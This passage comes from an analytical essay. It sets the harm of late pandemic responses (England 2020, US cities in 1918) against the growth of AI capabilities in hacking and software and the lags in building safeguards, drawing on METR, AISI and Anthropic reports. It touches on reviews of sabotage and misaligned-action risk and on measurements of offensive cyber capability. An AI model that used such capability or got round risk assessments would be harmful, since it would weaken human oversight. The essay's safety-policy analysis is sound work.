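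The American gap is easier to understand because the national figure combines New York, where the virus had spread widely by mid-March, with places where it was spreading more slowly. The fixed end date of 3 May also matters. An epidemic that people start to control a week earlier has had an extra week to subside by then, and many of the deaths that earlier action would prevent come after the count stops. This may be why, in *Excess Deaths and Hospital Admissions for COVID-19 Due to a Late Implementation*, an earlier Italian lockdown reduced cases by 60% but deaths by only 44% as of the same date.

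Timing can matter even less later in an epidemic. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would usually have reduced hospital admissions substantially. But shifting the start of the second lockdown by a week had no clear effect in either place. People had already been reducing their contacts before it began, so an earlier order would have prevented less growth.

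The 23,000 figure is therefore better expressed as a range. In models of England, starting the whole response a week earlier reduces first-wave deaths by between about half and three-quarters. The credible interval in the Imperial model alone runs from a reduction of about a fifth to one of two-thirds. Issuing only the legal order earlier, with the voluntary measures left in place, would probably have prevented fewer deaths, but none of these simulations isolates that effect.

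### What British advisers misjudged

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's group published the modelling that helped persuade the government to change course. The group assumed that infections would double every 3.8 to 5 days without intervention. Ferguson (2023), in *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, now puts the true figure for mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. On 20 March the government's modelling committee still gave a range of three to five days, and on 23 March SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group, concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than expected.

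Others think the error was bigger. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in European countries had doubled every three days on average before governments intervened, whereas early estimates, based mostly on China, were five to seven days. Ferguson argues that simple plots of British cases exaggerated the speed because testing was expanding. Pellis and colleagues' best evidence against this objection is that hospital and intensive care admissions in Italy, which depend less on how many people get tested, doubled every two to three days, and this is good evidence about Italy. In Britain, new hospital patients in the week from 16 March imply a doubling time of 3.7 days, although a single week of data is unreliable.

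An adviser who assumed that infections double every five days would expect a tenfold rise to take almost 17 days. If they double every four days, it takes 13 days, and if they double every three, it takes 10. If the adviser's mistake delayed the response by three days, infections would multiply by 1.7 during the delay at the four-day rate and double at the three-day rate.

The bigger mistake was underestimating how many people were already infected. Britain's records for 11 March listed only 16 hospital patients who had not caught the virus through travel. Ten days later, a more complete count found 2,156 COVID-19 patients in hospital. Even doubling every three days, 16 patients would have grown to only about 160, so the earlier records had missed more than 90% of patients. Ferguson estimates that the epidemic was about two weeks further along than it appeared from those records. At a doubling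 time of four days, two weeks is 3.5 doublings, or 11-fold growth. Getting the doubling time exactly right would have recovered only a few days of those two weeks.

Advisers knew they were missing cases, but Ferguson now considers SAGE's 10 March estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 infections in Britain a substantial underestimate. One scenario in the 16 March modelling would have delayed restrictions until 400 COVID-19 patients had entered intensive care in a single week, a level Britain had passed by 22 March.

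Governments also had to wait to see the effect of each new measure. Pellis and colleagues calculated that at least nine days usually passed between infection and a hospital test result. After Britain told people with symptoms to isolate from 13 March, confirmed cases kept rising at the old rate for nine days and grew about eightfold before growth slowed. At that rate, cases double about three times whenever a government waits to see whether one measure has worked before trying the next.

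Faster measurement helps in pandemic models for the same reason. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a policy that tightened and loosened automatically as case counts changed. Total cases were 80% lower when the counts were two days old than when they were fourteen days old.

### American cities in 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was closer to an experiment, because American cities chose their own measures and started them at different stages of their outbreaks. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch (2007) examined 17 of these cities in *Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic*. Their best-known comparison is between Philadelphia and St. Louis. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, allowed a large parade on 28 September, and did not close schools or ban gatherings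 until 3 October. St. Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and acted two days later.

The researchers estimated the difference in response time at about two weeks, or three to five doublings of an influenza epidemic, which would multiply infections by 8 to 32. Philadelphia's weekly excess death rate peaked at 257 per 100,000 people. In St. Louis, the peak while the measures were in place was 31, about an eighth as high. The difference was smaller over the whole autumn, when Philadelphia had 719 excess deaths per 100,000, 2.1 times St. Louis's 347. St. Louis had its worst weeks after it relaxed its restrictions.

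In the wider sample too, cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as the others, but the evidence for a lower total was weaker. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 cities over 24 weeks. Cities that acted sooner reached their peak later, with a strong correlation (−0.74). Acting late was much more weakly correlated with a higher peak (0.31) and with more deaths overall (0.37).

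Bootsma and Ferguson (2007), in *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, fitted an epidemic model to data from 16 cities. They estimated that public health measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%, and that many cities had introduced them too late and lifted them too early. Temporary measures leave most people without immunity, so the virus can return when the measures end. Their results also suggested that people cut their contacts on their own when many around them were dying, which would have narrowed the difference between cities that acted early and those that did not.

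Barro (2022), in *Non-pharmaceutical interventions and mortality in U.S. cities during the great influenza pandemic*, is more sceptical. He found that longer use of these interventions lowered the peak death rate relative to the average, but had a small and statistically insignificant effect on total deaths. He suggests this may be because each type of intervention lasted only about a month on average.

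These cities did not choose their timing at random, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how many people died. The pandemic spread broadly from east to west, so cities it reached later had more warning. Bootsma and Ferguson found that cities with high death rates in 1917, before the pandemic, also tended to have more excess deaths in 1918. The comparison is still valuable because it uses actual deaths. It suggests that delay had a large effect on the peak and a smaller, less certain effect on the total.

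Data from 2020 show a similar pattern. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the date of an order had only a modest effect on how long a region took to reach its peak, about one day when the researchers treated the date as a continuous variable. But the regions that acted latest took much longer to peak. The researchers suggest that orders may do much less good after a certain point.

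### Caution without orders

A late government order does less harm if people are already protecting themselves. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used mobile phone records to compare visits to similar American businesses on either side of boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points in the spring of 2020, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. Visits had begun to fall before the orders, and they fell further in places with more COVID-19 deaths.

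Sweden is the usual example of a country without a national lockdown. It advised people to keep their distance and work from home, banned gatherings of more than 50 people and moved secondary schools online, but most businesses stayed open. In his statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson cites his group's finding that Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in Denmark, where the rules were mandatory. But Sweden took longer than Denmark or the UK to bring the epidemic under control, and reduced transmission by less. Brazil also had no national lockdown. Ferguson says it did not suppress the virus until the autumn, and that the number of people already infected probably helped.

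This evidence weakens the case for crediting lockdowns with the whole benefit. It is much weaker evidence that timing didn't matter, because voluntary caution can also start early or late. People who stay home only after deaths rise in their area are responding to infections that happened several weeks earlier.

### Vaccines in 100 days

The 100 Days Mission, backed by the G7 countries and the vaccine coalition CEPI, aims to have a vaccine ready for wide use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days from the release of the virus's genetic sequence. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley and colleagues, 2024) simulated the pandemic with a vaccine ready in 100 days and estimated that this would have prevented 8.3 million deaths worldwide, most of them in lower-middle-income countries. With more manufacturing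 capacity and stronger health systems, the estimate rose to about 11 million.

The difference between 326 and 100 days is 226 days, which would be more than 56 doublings at a four-day doubling time. No epidemic can grow that much, because long before then people change their behaviour, governments impose restrictions and the virus runs out of people to infect. Over such a period, deaths depend on how many people remain unprotected each week, so the harm from delay is closer to a running total of weekly deaths than to exponential growth.

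The estimate also assumes that a working vaccine could have been found, tested and produced on that schedule, so it is not evidence that anyone can reach the goal. Its range of 7.7 to 8.7 million deaths looks narrow because it leaves out the chance that development fails.

### The price of acting early, or for too long

Ferguson says perhaps the most important lesson of March 2020 is that acting early saves lives at no extra economic cost, because a government that imposes restrictions sooner can also lift them sooner. Arnold and colleagues' results support him. In their simulation, acting a week earlier shortened full lockdown from 69 days to 35, if the government kept it in place until daily cases fell to the level England actually reached on 1 June. Restrictions were also 6.7% weaker on average in the simulation with two-day-old case counts than with fourteen-day-old counts, even though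 there were far fewer infections.

The argument for acting early depends on the threat being real. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine influenza at a US Army base, the federal government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. *Guillain-Barré syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (Schonberger et al., 1979) estimated that the vaccine caused just under one extra case of the syndrome, a paralysing illness, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Anyone who studies only actual pandemics will miss cases like this and underestimate the downsides of early action.

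Early action can also be wasted if people cannot keep it up. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* considers measures that a population can tolerate only once and for a limited time, so using them too soon can leave nothing for the peak. It adds that waiting to learn more is sometimes better, but that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to do so. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* notes that a measure that begins everywhere on the same day may come too early in some places and too late in others.

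Keeping restrictions for longer brought smaller gains than starting them sooner. In the Imperial model, extending England's first lockdown by two weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by early December, or a little over 4,000 per extra week, whereas starting it a week sooner would have prevented 23,000 by July. A long response can also harm people who gain little from it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence on learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell, 2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about 35% of a normal school year's learning. In retrospect, Ferguson thinks closing primary schools in the first wave probably had only a limited effect on transmission, though he still considers it justified by what people knew then.

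The economic evidence from 1918 is mixed. Correia, Luck and Verner (2022), in *Pandemics Depress the Economy, Public Health Interventions Do Not*, found that cities with earlier and longer public health measures did no worse economically afterwards. Lilley, Lilley and Rinaldi (2020), in *Public Health Interventions and Economic Growth*, replied that many of those cities were already growing faster before the pandemic, and that the data, adjusted for this, are too noisy to show an effect in either direction.

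According to Ferguson, in the early months of the pandemic nobody in Britain formally weighed the harm of overreacting against the harm of underreacting. He suspects that the scale of the social and economic harm involved made SAGE more willing to wait for better data.

Simulations can estimate the harm from delay once the modeller has assumed how fast the epidemic would have grown in the meantime, but they cannot show that people would have cooperated sooner. Comparisons between places reflect how people actually behaved. Cities that waited had much higher peaks, though these comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of timing from that of other differences between the places. Both kinds of evidence suggest that the relevant doubling time is the one that would have applied during the delay, after any voluntary response. In England, it may have been three times longer than the doubling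 time measured a week before. Frightened people slow an epidemic without being told to, but whether anything similar would slow a dangerous AI capability is a separate question.

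## How fast dangerous capabilities are growing

AI researchers can't count dangerous capabilities directly, so they mostly track the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Estimates for 2024 to early 2026 put its doubling time at roughly four to six months for both hacking and software work. The tests behind these estimates can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

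### How researchers measure a time horizon

METR's test suite has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times each task by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the times from its own quality checks.

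The AI model then attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length, t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × log(h/t)))

Here, *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

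A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon succeeds about half the time on such tasks overall, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The risk from a dangerous task therefore depends heavily on which of these groups the task is in.

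The success rate that matters also depends on the attack. A hacker who can keep trying unnoticed may need a model that works only one time in ten, while someone with a single chance needs a much higher success rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, so the doubling times are roughly comparable even though the time horizons are not.

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear goals that software can check. The models it tests do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. This gap probably affects the level of the time horizon more than its growth. If real attacks were always ten times harder than test tasks of the same length, the useful time horizon would be a tenth of the measured one, but it would double just as fast. Models would become dangerous 3.3 doublings later, or nearly 16 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

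### Doubling times for hacking and software

AISI applies the method to hacking tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. It timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Its main measure is the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Most of that period had already passed by November, so faster growth over the winter can't fully explain the revision. AISI had few models to fit a trend to, so a few new ones could change it considerably. Leaving out any one model still gives a February estimate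 between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the lower figure. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends.

For software, METR's best-known estimate of the doubling time, from March 2025, is about seven months. AISI reanalysed METR's newer data and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR's original estimate goes back to 2019, when progress was slower.

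Other researchers have also estimated doubling times for hacking. *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which Peters called a rough research note, applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours long, and found a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later used 291 tasks and worked with ten professional security experts. It estimated doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Over the whole period, the 50% time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

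| Estimate | Skill | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | About 7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data, 2026 | Software | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |
| Peters, July 2025 | Hacking | About five years | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
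| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The three estimates that cover only the period since 2024 agree fairly well, although they are based on different tasks and human experts. Their agreement is good evidence of how fast scores on this kind of test have risen. But the estimates are not fully independent, because all three come from applying METR's method to many of the same models, so a flaw in the method would affect them all.

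None of these figures, including the 4.7 months for hacking, covers biological weapons. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, at very different levels, but those trends don't measure how well AI can help someone make a virus. The 153-person laboratory trial tested models from only one period, and calculating a growth rate requires at least two comparable measurements.

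### Why the tests are running out

Lyptus's results show how much testing under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task can understate a model's capabilities. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus found, and an attacker could get it immediately by paying for more computing.

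Even with the cap, AISI has too few hard tasks left. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and the sixth too after AISI removed the cap. When a model hardly ever fails, its true time horizon could be slightly longer than the longest task or many times longer. The human timings are also least reliable for these six tasks, because AISI has only a few.

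METR issued its May 2026 warning about time horizons above 16 hours along with its result for an early version of Mythos Preview. At the time, it had not published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the best models had a time horizon of 16 hours that May and it kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would have passed 50 hours by December, but that is an extrapolation, and nobody has measured it with these tasks.

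Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to calibrate. To time a 50-hour task, a tester has to hire several experts for more than a week each, and some of them will fail the task. By the time the results are in, new models may be able to do it.

Anthropic has a similar problem with tests of AI research. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company said its most concrete task-based evaluations were beginning to "saturate" and no longer registered improvements. The company also became less confident in its assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research.

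### Evidence that growth is speeding up

Doubling times since 2024 are shorter than the averages since 2019, but Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that changes in the tests could have produced this apparent acceleration. METR's suite combines very short software tasks, which make up about the easiest quarter of the suite, with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, a steadily improving model will gain points faster once it reaches them. METR's scores did start rising faster at about that point.

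The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows an acceleration in 2024. Lewis points out that benchmark designers began releasing many more tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning that year, just as companies released models that were good at those things. The two measures may therefore be distorted in the same way. Lewis admits that this evidence is "far from conclusive", since a real acceleration would fit it too. Still, the objection makes the 2024 change alone weak evidence for continued acceleration.

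The jump at Mythos Preview is also hard to interpret. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic trained an unusually large model, in which case later models might return to a slower pace as computing power returned to its trend. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and not a lasting change in speed. Data on Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

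Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for an October 2026 assessment, held about 15 interviews and examined internal records of test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

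When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the industry's overall pace, though it is a less direct measure of what happened inside Anthropic.

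Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Anthropic said it redacted evidence because it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not find it decisive.

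Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must work for overall progress to double. Better models come from more computing power and from methods that use it more efficiently. If computing power grows no faster, methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Testing new methods takes computing power as well as labour, and in a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because researchers find the easiest improvements first, they also need increasing help to sustain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that labour is currently sped up about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is suggestive, but every step is a rough estimate, and people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

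If AI's help with research grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, the acceleration will compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

Anthropic's position has changed quickly. In August 2026, it did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. In November, it disclosed in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk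 Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In an interview published in November 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) connects this to the company's faster launch schedule. But a company can release models more often without making more progress each year, and an interview remark is weaker evidence about pace than METR's analysis of test scores.

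Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, but the evidence for the whole industry is weaker. Lewis finds that the logarithm of the time horizon follows the Epoch index fairly closely, so a speedup on the index can be roughly converted into a shorter doubling time. If software time horizons had been doubling every 4.2 months and their growth then sped up by a factor of 1.4, they would now double every three months. At Anthropic's estimated rate, they would double about every 2.2 months. Nobody has measured either figure directly, and both could be too low because the 4.2-month estimate already includes part of the faster period. Developers should still check that their safeguard plans would work at a doubling time of two or three months, because the tests that might rule out such a pace no longer work for the best models.

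### What a doubling of the measure means

Calling one model twice as capable as another requires a scale with equal units and a true zero. Celsius has equal units, but its zero is arbitrary, so 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has both properties. Someone who gets six questions out of ten on a mathematics test does better than someone who gets four, but that doesn't make them 50% better at mathematics.

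The time horizon seems to avoid this problem, since an hour is always the same length and zero hours is a meaningful zero. Lewis's best objection is that capability still isn't proportional to the time horizon. METR's figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so if capability were proportional, that single update would have added more of it than the entire history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

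Lewis proposes that time horizons grow exponentially because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a model whose ability improved at a steady rate would still show an exponentially growing time horizon. Research on how long people take to answer test questions generally supports this. METR also found that its own engineers maintained METR's code about ten times faster than its contractors did, at least partly because they knew the code better. In METR's data, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a score about six percentage points higher on the whole test, so the same results can form a straight line when plotted as scores and a steep curve when plotted as time horizons.

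A model's fitted time horizon can fall when its results improve. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes in the data lowers its 50% time horizon by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

These are good reasons not to treat a doubling as twice the ability or twice the danger. They matter much less when calculating a tolerable lag, which depends on the dates when models reach the trigger and the danger level. Any scale that ranks models in the same order gives the same two dates. In the earlier example, the trigger is 10 hours and the danger level is 40, so a doubling time of 4.7 months puts the dates 9.4 months apart whether a researcher plots hours, the logarithm of hours or test scores. A doubling can therefore serve as a unit of progress along a measured trend without being a fixed amount of capability.

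That reply still holds only if models keep moving along the trend at a predictable rate and the developer knows where the danger level lies on the scale. Lewis gives reasons to doubt both. If new sets of tasks changed the trend in 2024, the next set could change it again, and the danger level is difficult to locate if the test tracks the dangerous ability only loosely.

According to Lewis, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, or 2.3 doublings, while METR's studies went from finding that AI slowed software engineers by 20% to finding that it sped them up by 20%, with many caveats. This change in usefulness was important, but no one could have predicted its size from the time horizons.

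Lewis prefers to judge each risk by its own indicators, which for cyberattacks include recorded incidents, insurance premiums and newly discovered software flaws. These are closer to what people care about, but the most direct ones appear only after attacks have begun, so they are poor triggers for safeguards that take months to build. A simulated attack like The Last Ones is a useful compromise, because taking full control of a network is a meaningful result whatever scale is used to measure capability.

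### How infections differ from capabilities

An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others. AI time horizons, by contrast, have grown mainly because companies kept adding computing power and improving their methods. AI that does AI research makes this growth more like an epidemic, because better models help to produce better models, but this feedback works only while companies pay for the computers and choose to train the next model.

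There is also less reason to expect dangerous AI capabilities to slow down on their own, as epidemics do. An epidemic slows as the virus runs out of people to infect and frightened people stay at home. In England, voluntary distancing began a week before the lockdown, and the doubling time of cases rose from less than four days to about twelve. With AI, most of the people at risk from a dangerous model don't decide whether to build the next one, and a capability that alarms the public may attract customers. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and capital spending have both grown roughly exponentially. If METR is right about the past year, the doubling time for AI capabilities has shortened while concern about it was growing.

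Stopping the growth of dangerous AI capabilities would require far fewer people to cooperate than stopping COVID-19 in March 2020, when transmission depended on the daily contacts of millions of people. Only a small number of companies train the most capable models, and each could stop its own training with a single decision, although it might expect its rivals to continue.

Hacking ability differs from an epidemic even more in how it causes harm than in how it grows. Each infection carries some chance of death, so twice as many infections among similar people cause roughly twice as many deaths, at least while hospitals can cope. The harm from hacking ability is closer to having a threshold, since a model that completes 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones does not necessarily control half the network. Adding a safeguard late may do almost no harm if the model is still below the threshold,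 but above it the harm depends on how many people can use the model, for how long, and how well their targets defend themselves. The threshold is not perfectly sharp, because a model that can do half the work may still save a skilled attacker a lot of time.

Some of the harm from a late response is easier to reverse with AI than in an epidemic. A developer can withdraw a model or restrict access to it within a day, while Britain had to wait more than a week to see whether each new measure had reduced infections. But withdrawal works only while the developer controls every copy, and people inside the company still know how to build the model. After England's lockdown, cases fell by about 4% a day, whereas AI safeguards can reduce access to a dangerous capability but don't make the best models less capable.

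### Converting a week into months

An epidemic that doubles every three days goes through 2.3 doublings in a week, growing fivefold. A model time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would take 11 months to grow as much. The table converts a one-week delay in an epidemic into the equivalent delay in AI progress, for three speeds of each. The row for a twelve-day doubling time corresponds to England after voluntary distancing began.

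| Doubling time of infections | Doublings in one week | Months of AI progress, D = 8 | D = 4.7 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 days | 1.8 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| 12 days | 0.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The range is wide, from less than two months to more than a year and a half, so a comparison such as "a week in a pandemic is like a year in AI" should include both doubling times. Conversely, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, the 8.5-month lag in the earlier example allows as much growth as about five and a half days of an epidemic that doubles every three days.

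AI developers therefore have far more calendar time than health officials had for the same relative growth, but they also need more. St. Louis introduced its measures two days after reporting its first civilian influenza cases, whereas engineers have taken months to build some of the classifiers that protect against biological misuse. Eleven months would be a very slow reaction to an outbreak, but it is not absurdly long for a company that has to test a model, agree on what the results mean and build a new safeguard.

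The conversion applies only to growth and can't be extended to deaths. In simulations where England responded a week earlier, first-wave deaths fell by about half to three-quarters because deaths followed infections. An 11-month delay in AI safeguards might cause no harm if models were still three doublings below the danger level when the delay began. If they were half a doubling below it, they would cross it in a little over two months, almost nine months before the safeguards arrived.

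## How long testing and safeguards have taken

Dated documents from AI companies and outside testers make it possible to reconstruct a few actual lags. Most of the recorded lags are between three weeks and four months, which is shorter than one doubling time at the rates researchers were then measuring. The true lags were probably longer, because companies often suspect a capability before they write about it, and in several cases they had built much of the safeguard before the recorded lag began.

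### From release to a published test result

METR needs one to two weeks or more to estimate a model's time horizon, including preparation and the test runs. Staff first set up access to the model. If it is unreleased, they build access controls. If it is open-weight, they find a company that will run it reliably without keeping a copy of METR's private tasks. They then try the model on a small practice set to choose its supporting software and fix failures unrelated to ability.

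METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number. For nine of the models, the table compares the date in METR's log with the release date.

| Model | Released | METR's result | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 4 April 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
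| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 (restricted) | 8 May 2026 | 31 |

The median gap is 25 days, or about 0.2 doublings if software time horizons double every 4.2 months. The longest, for Gemini 3 Pro, is 0.6 doublings, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two days after that gap ended. A long gap does not necessarily mean that testing was slow, because METR has limited staff and prioritizes models whose results matter to a risk assessment. Published numbers can also change later, as they did in March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

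When METR publishes on release day, it must have had the model beforehand, for at least a week or two by its own account of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on its tests of Mythos Preview, explains that the company gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as hacking and weapons development. Anthropic's own staff got the first early version on 24 February, six weeks before the restricted release, so outside testers probably had the model for six weeks at most.

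### Reviews of the companies' own risk reports

A test score alone doesn't show how much risk a model poses. Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk from its models is low, and METR reviews some of these reports. The reviews take longer than time-horizon estimates, and the model a review covers is often no longer the company's best by the time the review is published.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* appeared on 28 October 2025, five months after the model it covered, Claude Opus 4, became public. METR was faster with a report on Opus 4.6 dated 11 February 2026, publishing its review on 12 March. But it did not publish its review of another February report, on the risk that AI automates research, until 8 May. By then, Anthropic's staff had spent ten weeks using Mythos Preview, which the company considered significantly more capable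 than Opus 4.6.

Examining several companies at once did not take much longer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the four weeks up to 16 March, and METR published it about nine weeks later, on 19 May.

In the March review, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with its developer's intentions. But it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR was more critical. It would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only the evidence in the report. That evidence included a staff survey with too few participants, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a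 "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any major field of research.

In both reviews, METR relied partly on what had happened since release. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to protect people from a model that is already dangerous when it is released.

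Anthropic's August 2026 report describes its models as of 15 July. On 5 November, 3.7 months later, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the outside warning may have come 0.9 doublings late at the 4.2-month pace, or 1.2 doublings late if capability was by then doubling every three months.

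### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections the company requires for models that reach its capability threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Under the weaker ASL-2, the company trained models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, and more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than governments.

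Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, launched on 24 February 2025, to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold to need only ASL-2 protections. But the model had improved on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and Anthropic expected future models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, it decided to protect its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not tests had shown a need. The protections took effect with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, 87 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

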